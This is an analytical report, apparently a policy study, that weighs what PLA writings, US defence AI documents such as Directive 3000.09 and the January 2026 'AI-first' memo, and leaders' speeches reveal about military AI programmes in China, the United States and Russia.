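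The fullest scheme in Iida's paper for dividing command between people and AI comes from a 2019 PLA Daily article by Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the Academy of Military Science. The article divides command into three levels. At the tactical level, it proposes giving AI systems command authority in fast-moving tasks such as missile defence, because people react too slowly. People would take direct command in politically sensitive cases. AI could also take over part of campaign planning. People would still decide when to start and stop fighting, and would make the decisions about weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Li Minghai thinks AI might eventually make even strategic decisions without human involvement.

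The last main claim concerns the "cognitive domain", meaning what enemy leaders, soldiers and citizens know, feel and believe. Takagi found officers who compared operations in this domain to online advertising. An army would study people's browsing and shopping records to work out what would influence them, then send each group suitable messages, including false ones. Pollpeter and Kerrigan add that Chinese writers want to corrupt the data and algorithms that an enemy's machines depend on. A report that the PLA is investing in "cognitive" operations could therefore refer to fake videos or to attacks on targeting software.

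Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng combined most of these ideas in a PLA Daily essay on 24 November 2026. They write that a single commander used to interpret the battle, but that people and machines are coming to share this work, with people judging quality and machines handling quantity. Soldiers, drones and command posts would each interpret what they see, so the force could keep working after losing its headquarters. Commanders would use the machine's estimates of the enemy's likely actions to choose a plan that was good enough in the time available, rather than look for the best one.

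The theory is intelligible, but Zhang and Meng do not name any system, unit or date. Chinese verbs have no tense, so a translator has to choose between writing that the intelligent combat system "warns" of enemy moves and that it "will warn" of them. Choosing "warns" can make a theory about future war read like a description of equipment that the PLA already has.

### Four surveys of the writings

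| Survey | Texts | Period | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles from six media outlets | October 2017 to December 2020 | Searched for two terms and sorted the articles by theme | 34 articles discuss human-machine teams, but the writers agree on no definition of intelligent warfare |
| Takagi | About 370 PLA Daily articles on military theory | 2023 | Examined every theory article of the year | 132 refer to military AI, including 40 on decision-making |
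| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 journals and the news media | January 2024 to July 2025 | Reviewed articles, or abstracts where the full text was unavailable | Most of the research concerns weapons and kill chains |
| Lim | More than 145,000 PLA Daily articles | January 2018 to June 2026 | Searched the full texts for keywords | Articles mentioning AI rose 2.6-fold between 2018 and 2025 |

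The three studies answer different questions because they sampled different texts. Takagi included articles that weren't about AI, so he could measure how much of the PLA's published theory concerned it (about 36% of the articles in 2023). Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", so every article they found was about the subject. Their sample can show what Chinese writers on AI think, but not how much attention the PLA pays to AI. Wang and colleagues looked at engineering journals, which are closer to actual research than newspapers are.

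Wang and colleagues' sample has a weakness, though. They started with some journals and added others as they found them, keeping those with several AI articles by PLA-affiliated authors. They argue that the journals are representative partly because the research in them matches the PLA's stated goal of faster kill chains, which is somewhat circular. A different set of journals might have included more work on, say, military medicine, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be covered elsewhere.

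The surveys agree that command and decision-making are among the PLA's main interests. An earlier CSET study of 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 found something similar, with experts forecasting better detection, targeting and strikes. But the surveys' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a source and so tend to reach similar conclusions. The newspaper PLA Daily supplied 69% of Pollpeter and Kerrigan's articles and all of Takagi's and Lim's.

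The studies disagree about whether Chinese officers worry that AI could cause a war. In their RAND study, Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or AI escaping human control, and suggest that these may be blind spots. Takagi found PLA Daily articles about both, including the fear that military operations could move faster than political leaders can think. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found writers who thought that cheap robots would make war more likely. The findings probably differ mostly because the studies drew on different kinds of text. An engineer writing about how drones keep formation has little reason to discuss escalation, while an officer writing for a newspaper's theory page has room to. An American diplomat who relied only on the RAND study might wrongly conclude that Chinese officers had never considered that AI could cause a war.

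### Who has the last word

Lim's main finding is that PLA Daily keeps promising that human commanders will make the final decision. Articles that explicitly say so rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Most of this increase simply reflects how much more the newspaper now writes about AI:

2018: 45 ÷ 967 = about 4.7 per 100 AI articles

2025: 153 ÷ 2,513 = about 6.1 per 100 AI articles

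At the 2018 rate, the newspaper would have printed about 117 such articles in 2025, so only 36 of the 108 extra articles reflect a greater emphasis on the commander. If it had printed 14 more in 2018, the rate would not have risen. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the promise became only slightly more common among them. The newspaper has not dropped the promise as its enthusiasm for AI has grown, but the figures are weak evidence that it now insists on the promise more strongly.

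Keyword counts have other limits. A search for phrases like "the commander decides" can return an article that explains American policy, or one that repeats a slogan in its last line. The count gives a long argument and a passing remark equal weight, and it doesn't show whether the writers chose the phrase or followed an editor's instruction. Lim accepts that the numbers measure how often the newspaper frames an issue in a certain way, rather than what each article means.

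"Final authority" is also vague. Yuan Yun's scheme leaves the most important decisions with people while AI systems command the missile defences. A commander who approves the rules and then lets a machine choose every target could still claim to have had final authority. The slogan is therefore compatible with a great deal of machine autonomy, and its 153 repetitions don't amount to a promise to keep a person in charge of each attack.

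Lim treats the slogan as evidence of institutional commitment rather than sincerity. PLA Daily prints nothing without authorisation, so the PLA has chosen to stand behind a position that the newspaper has printed for eight years, whether or not the officers who approved it believe it. This is a sensible way to read an official newspaper, but the commitment is weaker than the tied hands of the signalling models, because nobody outside the PLA could punish it for breaking the promise and few people would know if it did. The officers who read the newspaper have the strongest interest in the promise, since it assures them that machines will not take their jobs.

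Lim sees a contradiction between this promise and what Xi has done. Of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, only one remains, and he is a disciplinary officer who has never commanded troops in the field. Three American researchers, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, have argued from procurement records that Chinese leaders may want AI to compensate for weak officers. Lim found almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had found none in the 52 articles they studied, although several of the writers hoped that AI would help the PLA catch up with the American military.

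The contradiction may be smaller than Lim suggests. A tool that drafts plans for an inexperienced general makes up for some of the general's weaknesses but leaves the general the right to decide. The PLA could buy thousands of such tools without contradicting its slogan. Newspapers and contracts cannot settle whether the general would ever overrule the machine.

Lim also looked for PLA Daily articles saying that officers frightened by purges may file false reports and that AI systems may then learn from those reports, but found none. The newspaper covers AI's dependence on data and the faking of data separately. Since 2018 it has run some 340 articles that link AI to data quality. It mentioned faked data 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued rules against "fabricated training results".

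Lim suggests that the officers either have not noticed the problem or cannot write about it. An analyst can't tell which from their silence, because no editor of the party's military newspaper would print an article about it either way. The silence does show where open debate in the PLA stops. Lim also argues that the army cannot work on a problem it cannot name in its own press. That is probably true of public debate, but a technical team with access to secret reports could check its data for lies without publishing anything about it.

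### What the writings support

The writings and the decisions around them make it very likely that military AI is a real priority with people and money behind it. The essays alone would not be enough to show this, since officers will write about whatever the leader mentions. But Wang and colleagues also describe two organisational changes. In April 2024 the PLA set up an Information Support Force to run its networks. In June 2025 it turned a college of NUDT into a separate university for that force, with a higher rank and ten majors, including big data and "intelligent vision". Neither change was only about AI, but both provided staff and careers for the kind of work the essays recommend. PLA procurement records, discussed in more detail later, also include many requests for AI.

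These writings are also good evidence of which problems Chinese researchers are trying to solve. Wang and colleagues found papers on recognising radar jamming, sharpening underwater images, inferring the purpose of an approaching drone, and planning routes for swarms. A working algorithm takes months to develop, much longer than an essay on the future of war, so dozens of papers on the same problem suggest that somebody is funding the work. They don't show that the work has succeeded. Wang and colleagues reasonably infer from the number of papers on swarms that the technology is still under development.

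Admissions of weakness are the most believable part of the literature. Chinese authors complain that they have too little real data, particularly on air combat and underwater warfare, that commanders do not understand AI well enough to ask it sensible questions, and that an enemy could deceive their systems with false signals. Three researchers at the PLA's logistics university write that AI cannot yet optimise supply deliveries as they hope. They blame unreliable algorithms and problems with energy supply and the control of humanoid robots. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on another 59 journal articles, published between 2020 and 2022, in which Chinese defence experts discussed such obstacles.

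These admissions may still overstate the problems, because research papers usually begin by describing a problem as unsolved to justify publication. The most credible complaint is the shortage of data. Authors in several fields make it, and it is plausible because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

Some of the complaints may also be out of date. *Overtaking on the Curve?*, John Lee's 2023 study, reported that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones thought the PLA was still far from any revolutionary use of AI. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed NUDT researchers testing swarm software on real drones, and reported that one operator could control more than 200 of them. A televised demonstration is easier than a battle in which the enemy jams the radio links, but it shows more than a paper on the same subject would.

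### What they leave out

None of this shows which AI weapons the PLA has in service. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that their sources may not reflect the systems the PLA is developing or deploying. Wang and colleagues found many reports of particular units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, and others about its use in education and training. In PLA publications, they found "only conceptual discussions" of faster decisions in battle and machines that fight together, apart from tests and displays such as the drone demonstration.

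Wang and colleagues note that Chinese media describe AI in logistics in a depth that they rarely offer for weapons. One explanation is that the PLA uses AI in logistics but not yet in its kill chains. Another is that it lets journalists cover only logistics. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army with a working AI targeting system would let convincing evidence of it into the press 30% of the time, and that an army without one would produce similar-looking evidence 5% of the time. Finding no such evidence should then lower an analyst's estimate that the system exists from 50% to about 42%, which is far too small a drop to plan a defence around.

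The articles are just as unhelpful about rules on autonomy. They contain opinions on how much to delegate, some from the PLA's most important research academy, but no rules on which weapons may choose their own targets, who must approve such weapons, or what tests they must pass first. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers at least some of these points for American officers. If the PLA has a similar order, it is probably in the secret part of its doctrine.

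Secret work is the largest gap in this evidence. Wang and colleagues say they may have found so little on escalation and weapons of mass destruction because the PLA restricts some sensitive topics to classified or internal journals. The same could be true of the PLA's most advanced systems. If so, a new technique may disappear from the open journals once it becomes useful, and an analyst counting papers would think interest was falling just as the PLA began to build something with it.

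### Learning from American wars

Chinese officers often argue for AI by describing what other countries do. In June 2026 three of them, Yang Lihua, Shi Guanglei and Zhang Qizu, published a PLA Daily article on how AI is changing military education. They list eight changes, such as the move from textbooks to simulators and from uniform courses to personal ones. Six of their examples come from the American armed forces, one from Britain, one from Slovenia and none from China. The article is good evidence that the PLA studies how the US Marine Corps trains drone operators. Its example of training plans based on pilots' eye movements comes from the US Air Force, though a careless reader could think Chinese pilots already have such plans.

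In April 2026, a few weeks after the American and Israeli attack on Iran, PLA Daily published a commentary on the use of AI in the campaign. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that the commentary called the war a "turning point" and the first in which an army had used AI throughout the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning strikes and assessing the results. The commentary said it was "inevitable" that AI would rapidly be converted into fighting power, and urged the PLA to concentrate on battlefield awareness, including systems that track targets in real time and predict what an enemy intends.

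The commentary is strong evidence of what the PLA thinks happened, or at least of what it wants its officers to think. It is much weaker evidence about Chinese programmes, because the American campaign was enough to prompt it, regardless of what software the PLA already had. It also can't confirm how well AI worked in Iran, because Chinese commentators depended largely on foreign reports. An American who cites the commentary as proof that AI won the campaign may be relying on claims that began as American publicity.

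Past experience suggests such commentary can still matter later. After watching the 1991 Gulf War, Chinese leaders took two years to issue new strategic guidelines and eight to issue new joint doctrine. If the war on Iran has a similar effect, the first reliable signs would be changes in training or in the next edition of a textbook, and they might not appear before 2028.

The PLA also condemns the United States for pursuing some of what PLA officers themselves recommend. When Google relaxed its limits on military uses of AI in February 2025, one of the PLA's official social media accounts warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". In one article, researchers at NUDT predicted that unmanned systems would become the main actors in war and wrote that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. They may sincerely fear American weapons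 and want Chinese ones for that reason. Because the PLA expresses both criticism and enthusiasm, neither alone is a reliable guide to what limits China would accept.

### Blueprint, debate, loyalty or deterrence

The evidence best fits a professional debate, held under a priority that Xi has set and within limits that the party enforces. In War on the Rocks in 2020, Michael Dahm described the writings as a debate and called the PLA "opaque" about its actual AI strategy. Bassler and Noon (2021) wrote in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization, "let alone a formal plan". The PLA may have agreed on a definition since then, but in autumn 2026 its writers still disagreed about whether intelligentized war had arrived, which suggests that they were not all explaining the same plan.

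The published essays are mostly proposals, without the assigned tasks and deadlines that a blueprint would need. In November 2026, for example, Li Shuwu proposed in PLA Daily that the PLA use AI to turn military theory into practice, and wrote that this "needs" new systems for analysing trends, simulating future wars and updating theory. The PLA may well have a blueprint for intelligentized war, since Xi's target of a world-class force by mid-century would require much planning. Any such blueprint is probably secret, and the essays are at most an indirect guide to it.

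Some of the writing is a display of loyalty. Officers began to use Xi's words about unmanned forces after he did, and the PLA Daily essay of 27 October opens with his remarks on military theory. People's Navy, the Chinese navy's newspaper, ran a series to help sailors understand what Xi meant at the 2022 congress, including Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Loyalty helps explain why there are so many articles, so their number should not be treated as a measure of progress. It explains their content less well, since officers don't need to discuss an algorithm for cleaning up sonar images to flatter Xi. Lim found that when PLA Daily defends the authority of human commanders, it uses operational arguments more than 20 times as often as arguments about party control. Lim points out that officers can serve political ends with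 operational language, but a simple show of loyalty would probably mention the party more.

The essays seem unlikely to be meant to deter the United States, because they complain about poor data and commanders who don't understand the technology. Most appear only in Chinese and address Chinese officers, even if the editors know that foreigners read them too. Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a PLA Daily essay on artificial general intelligence, reached English readers on an American internet forum. Deterrence better explains the military parade of September 2025, where the government displayed "unmanned intelligent" units to the world, and perhaps the televised swarm of 200 drones. The parade is therefore a better starting point for studying what China wants its rivals to fear, while the theory pages of PLA Daily are more useful for learning what Chinese officers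 still find difficult.

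## What American defence AI strategies show

The Pentagon, unlike the PLA, publishes many of its orders on AI, so a foreign analyst can search American documents for tasks, deadlines and responsible officials, as well as opinions about future war. These documents leave little doubt that the United States has a large military AI programme, but they reveal much less about which autonomous weapons it has or plans to use.

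### From the first strategy to an "AI-first" force

The Pentagon wrote its first AI strategy, which was classified, in 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. The summary cited Chinese and Russian investment as a reason to hurry, and assigned a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through the forces. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the strategy did not fully describe the resources needed to carry it out. That year the department merged the center into a larger Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which still runs much of this work.

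In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles requiring military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy of November 2023 replaced the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy. It promised commanders faster and better decisions, and treated good data as something everything else depended on. It mostly set goals rather than deadlines.

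| Text | President | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, 2018 | Trump | Replaced by the 2023 strategy |
| Ethical principles, 2020 | Trump | Part of the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but absent from the January 2026 memo |
| Data and AI strategy, 2023 | Biden | Overtaken by the January 2026 memo, which does not mention it |
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 | Obama | Replaced by the 2023 version |
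| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Biden | Latest public version, though an update was due in September 2026 |
| "AI-first" memo, January 2026 | Trump | In force |

### Orders and slogans in the January 2026 memo

Many of the orders in Hegseth's memo are specific enough to test, but success would be much easier to judge for some of its seven Pace-Setting Projects than for others.

| Project | What it is for | Could an outsider tell whether it had worked? |
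|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI | Partly, if new tactics or equipment reach other units |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking targets | Partly, but most of the evidence would be secret |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations of war against enemies that use AI | Hardly |
| Open Arsenal | Turning intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years" | Only if the Pentagon said when the clock starts and what counts as a weapon |
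| Project Grant | Changing deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure" | No |
| GenAI.mil | Leading AI models for three million staff, at all classification levels | Yes, by counting users and models |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for using AI agents in office work | Yes, if the department releases the playbook |

Hegseth did not name the projects' leaders in the memo. Their monthly reports go to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering, so even when an order is precise, only people inside the Pentagon may be able to check whether it was carried out.

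The orders on data are among the most specific. Every part of the department had until 8 February to give the CDAO a catalogue of its data. The CDAO can order the release of any of it to people with a security clearance and a valid purpose, and an office that refuses has seven days to justify its refusal. The Department of War memo notes that a memorandum of May 2021 already required the catalogues. By renewing the order, Hegseth therefore partly admitted that officials had not fully complied in more than four years. This was easy for him to admit, because most of the delay had happened under his predecessor.

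Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Testing and certification are among the "blockers" he wanted it to remove. Read literally, the board's waiver power might extend to the Pentagon's own review of autonomous weapons, but the memo does not mention that review.

Another order could make later evidence harder to interpret. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI now face a review of their funding, which gives commanders a reason to add AI whether or not it is useful. The number of American exercises that use AI might otherwise have been a good index of adoption, in Jervis's sense, but after January 2026 an analyst should expect it to rise even if units gain little from the technology.

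Slogans can still affect what officials do. Hegseth wrote in his memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official choosing between another month of tests and an earlier delivery now knows that the secretary prefers the earlier delivery, even though Hegseth did not explain what he meant by alignment and nobody could check whether the department had complied. "Military AI Dominance" gives the same official no guidance, because the memo contains no measure of dominance.

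### "Any lawful use"

The order on contract terms is the easiest for outsiders to check, because companies have to agree to the terms. Hegseth gave the department until 8 July to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the language cannot use its own policies to forbid a lawful military use.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, rejected changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous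 Weapon Systems* (2026). The government was willing to lose a leading supplier over this clause, so it evidently took the clause seriously.

The dispute is weaker evidence that the Pentagon had decided to build the weapons that Anthropic's safeguards ruled out. A government with such a plan would have demanded the clause, but so would one that disliked letting a company veto military decisions. Trump's later orders fit the second motive at least as well. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

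### What survived the change of president

Much of the 2026 memo overlaps with the 2023 strategy, which also sought better data, fewer policy barriers, more technical staff and faster kill chains. The CDAO, which the Biden administration created, gained power under Trump.

The biggest changes were in speed and in the treatment of risk. In August 2023 the Pentagon set up a task force to study generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, and recommend how to use it safely. By January 2026 Hegseth wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release. The 2023 strategy made responsible AI part of its foundation, while Hegseth discussed the subject under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". He complained there about ideological "tuning" of models and company limits on their use, and ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the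 memo. He did not say whether the ethical principles adopted in 2020 by the first Trump administration would still apply.

The aims that the Trump and Biden administrations shared are a better guide to what the United States will still be doing in 2030 than the language on responsibility, which has changed with the president and could change again in 2029. Officials in the two administrations disagreed about a great deal, so their agreement on data and faster targeting is unlikely to reflect the enthusiasm of only one faction. However, they did not reach that agreement entirely independently, since many of the same career officials and contractors advised both administrations.

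### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does one or the other. Even Pentagon officials have encouraged this belief. One states in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out before the directive's 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text does not contain it either.

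The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can step in and stop them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the popular terms. A human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised one, and "out of the loop" with a fully autonomous one.

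The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous uses by what the operator decides, even if the technology is identical. If an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and launches a drone to find and hit them, the use is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead sends the drone to search a valley and destroy any tank of a certain model, the use is autonomous, because the directive treats a model of tank as a general class of targets. A drone designed for both uses counts as an autonomous weapon.

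The designers of all these weapons must let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The American government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a deliberately flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation. According to the Congressional Research Service, judgement covers wider decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who releases drones over a defined area for one hour could therefore satisfy the requirement without approving each target, provided the weapons had passed the necessary tests and reviews.

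An autonomous weapon normally has to pass a senior review twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Among other things, they check that:

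- the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions
- its design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets
- realistic tests, including likely enemy countermeasures, have taken place or are planned
- lawyers have reviewed it

The senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that fire at objects such as missiles to defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden attack, or autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

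The 2023 revision kept this structure. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of it, told reporters that it "doesn't change the approval requirements", according to Breaking Defense (2023). But it differs in places from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from choosing new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. The revision drops that provision and exempts semi-autonomous weapons from review only if they have no autonomous mode. It also adds an exemption for supervised weapons that defend drones and unmanned ships. These changes to the text are small, but they concern situations that have become common in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between drones and their operators.

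A foreign government that misreads American policy as a ban on autonomous weapons may be reassured by a limit that doesn't exist. It may also treat the first American autonomous weapon as a broken promise, even though the published policy had always allowed it.

### What the directive cannot show

The directive is good evidence of the Pentagon's declared rules, but it reveals almost nothing about whether autonomous weapons exist. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. As Breaking Defense (2023) noted, this could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or that every such weapon had received a waiver. After the revision, the department would not tell reporters whether any reviews had taken place, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). As of March 2026, senior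 officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

The rules are now in doubt. In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no new version appears to be public. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it.

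An update could widen the directive as well as loosen it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that chooses targets and assigns weapons to them, because the important decision will increasingly be made there. The current text applies to weapon systems, which people usually take to mean the drone or missile. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more limited update but complains that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means.

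### Budgets, Congress and auditors

Analysts can compare American documents with a public budget, which they can rarely do in such detail for China. In late 2025 the Pentagon created the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops drones, with $225 million. It requested roughly $54 billion for the group for the 2027 fiscal year, about 240 times as much. Congress can refuse the money, and some of it may have moved from other drone programmes. Even so, a request of this size is much stronger evidence of a programme than the phrase "AI-first".

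Budgets can also cast doubt on a promise. In NSPM-11, Trump called for "rigorous" testing of military AI. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the budget of its independent testing office by two-thirds. This suggests that independent testing was not a priority, though it doesn't prove that the promise was insincere, because the office does not do all the Pentagon's testing.

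Congress has made it harder for the Pentagon to change its rules on autonomous weapons secretly. The defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and must report to them every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, a law for the 2026 fiscal year also requires notice of any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Foreigners may never see these reports, but the reports still make it riskier for the Pentagon to publish a false account, since members of the opposing party may know it is false.

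In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would write a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, require methods for people to stop autonomous weapons, and forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. If these rules became law, a defence secretary could not revoke them by memo. Democrats wrote most of the text, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Liang was unsure it would pass Congress, and the House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion.

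Congressional oversight does not always produce answers. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that rewriting the directive in 90 days was hasty, and asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. A week later, NOTUS reported that Gallego had received no reply.

Audits are another check, but a slow one. The Pentagon had never passed a full financial audit when Hegseth issued his AI strategy, so AI spending is hard to trace through its accounts. According to Holland & Knight, one of the strategy's companion memos reorganised the department's main data system, partly to achieve a clean audit for the 2028 fiscal year.

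On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed services' drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The speech alone would have been modest evidence of intent, but Vincent (2026) obtained a much more detailed order, dated 30 November, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project, signed the order. They planned to consult Congress by the end of December, choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October.

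The leaked order is good evidence that Hegseth has decided to create the command, but weaker evidence that it will exist on time, because a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress passes no law, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, which might produce something less than the headquarters he announced. However, the Senate committee's draft would order the Pentagon to create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The plan is more likely to outlast Hegseth because two branches of government that often disagree were asking for something similar.

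### Annexes, salesmanship and elections

The United States keeps part of its defence AI strategy secret. Hegseth's memo has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11. An analyst who counts only the public projects will probably underestimate the programme and may miss its most sensitive parts.

The Pentagon also uses public documents to persuade Americans. Members of Congress decide the budget, and companies decide whether to bid for contracts, so a defence secretary has reason to describe the rival as close behind and the opportunity as enormous. The law firm Holland & Knight read the January memos mainly as a guide to what the Pentagon will buy, and advised contractors to prepare for faster development. A Chinese analyst could mistake the same passages for a warning to Beijing. In the memo, phrases like "wartime approach" refer to contracting, hiring and computer security approvals,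 so they are poor evidence that anyone expects a war soon.

A presidential memorandum guarantees little about what the next president will do. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI. An accompanying framework prohibited agencies from using AI in certain ways, including removing humans from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance less than 20 months later. The rescission doesn't show that he wants a machine to make nuclear decisions, and the United States still promises human control in other statements.

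### How China reads these texts

Chinese officials have long treated American military technology as a bid for supremacy. China's defence white paper of July 2019, published five months after the summary of the first American AI strategy, did not mention the strategy but accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology and institutions. PLA writers had drawn similar lessons from the Third Offset.

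The American documents now support much of this reading. Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that he would secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", an aim about as ambitious as the one China accuses the United States of pursuing. The 2018 summary was milder and also mentioned working with allies and setting norms for the safe use of AI. Both documents are evidence of what American leaders want, but they don't show that the United States can achieve such an advantage or that it would attack China if it did.

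The documents give less support to the PLA's warning in February 2025 that the United States might be "opening Pandora's box". The immediate cause was a change in Google's rules, and Pentagon policy had already allowed autonomous weapons for more than 12 years. The warning is right that this policy contains no ban, but it omits the tests, legal reviews and senior approvals that the policy requires. These requirements are relevant to whether the United States had abandoned restraint.

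China's proposals are also narrower than its warnings. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, it described unacceptable weapons as those that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn to exceed human expectations. Most weapons that Directive 3000.09 allows would fall outside that description, as would most drones that Chinese officers write about.

American officials are no more careful in what they say about China. Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but gave no evidence. PLA Daily has printed promises to keep humans in command for years, and its readers could find this accusation as unfair as Americans might find the one about Pandora's box. The promises may be insincere, but the accusation does not help an analyst find out, because an American president who wants faster adoption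 of AI would have reason to make it whether or not it was true.

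## What leaders' speeches reveal

Leaders' remarks should be better evidence than an essay in PLA Daily, because presidents and party leaders can order the programmes that officers and officials only propose, and they usually know whether a secret one exists. But leaders also speak to voters, allies, rivals and schoolchildren, and most of what they say about AI has no consequences for them. How much a remark proves depends on whom the leader was addressing, what consequences the leader would have faced for a false statement, and what the government did afterwards.

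### Putin's lesson for schoolchildren

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He also called AI the future of all humankind and said it brought "colossal opportunities" and threats that were hard to predict, as Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017).

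Putin was giving an "open lesson" for the first day of the school year, which more than a million children were expected to watch online. The event was meant to help older pupils choose a career. According to the transcript in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), Putin listed promising fields in his opening remarks, such as space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science, but not AI. He also told the children that some countries had more people and better technology than Russia, which therefore needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty.

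The AI remark came later. AAP's *Putin* (2017) reported that Putin then said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly. He promised Russia would share its know-how with other nations. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender.

Putin's complaint about monopolies sounds more like the worry of a country that might fall behind than the plan of one that expected to win. A government confident of leading would have had less reason to make it. The remark committed him to little, since he promised no money, set no date, and was speaking to teenagers, who had little power to hold him to it. A leader with no AI programme could have said the same thing as easily as one with a large programme, so the remark is weak evidence of which kind of leader he was, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

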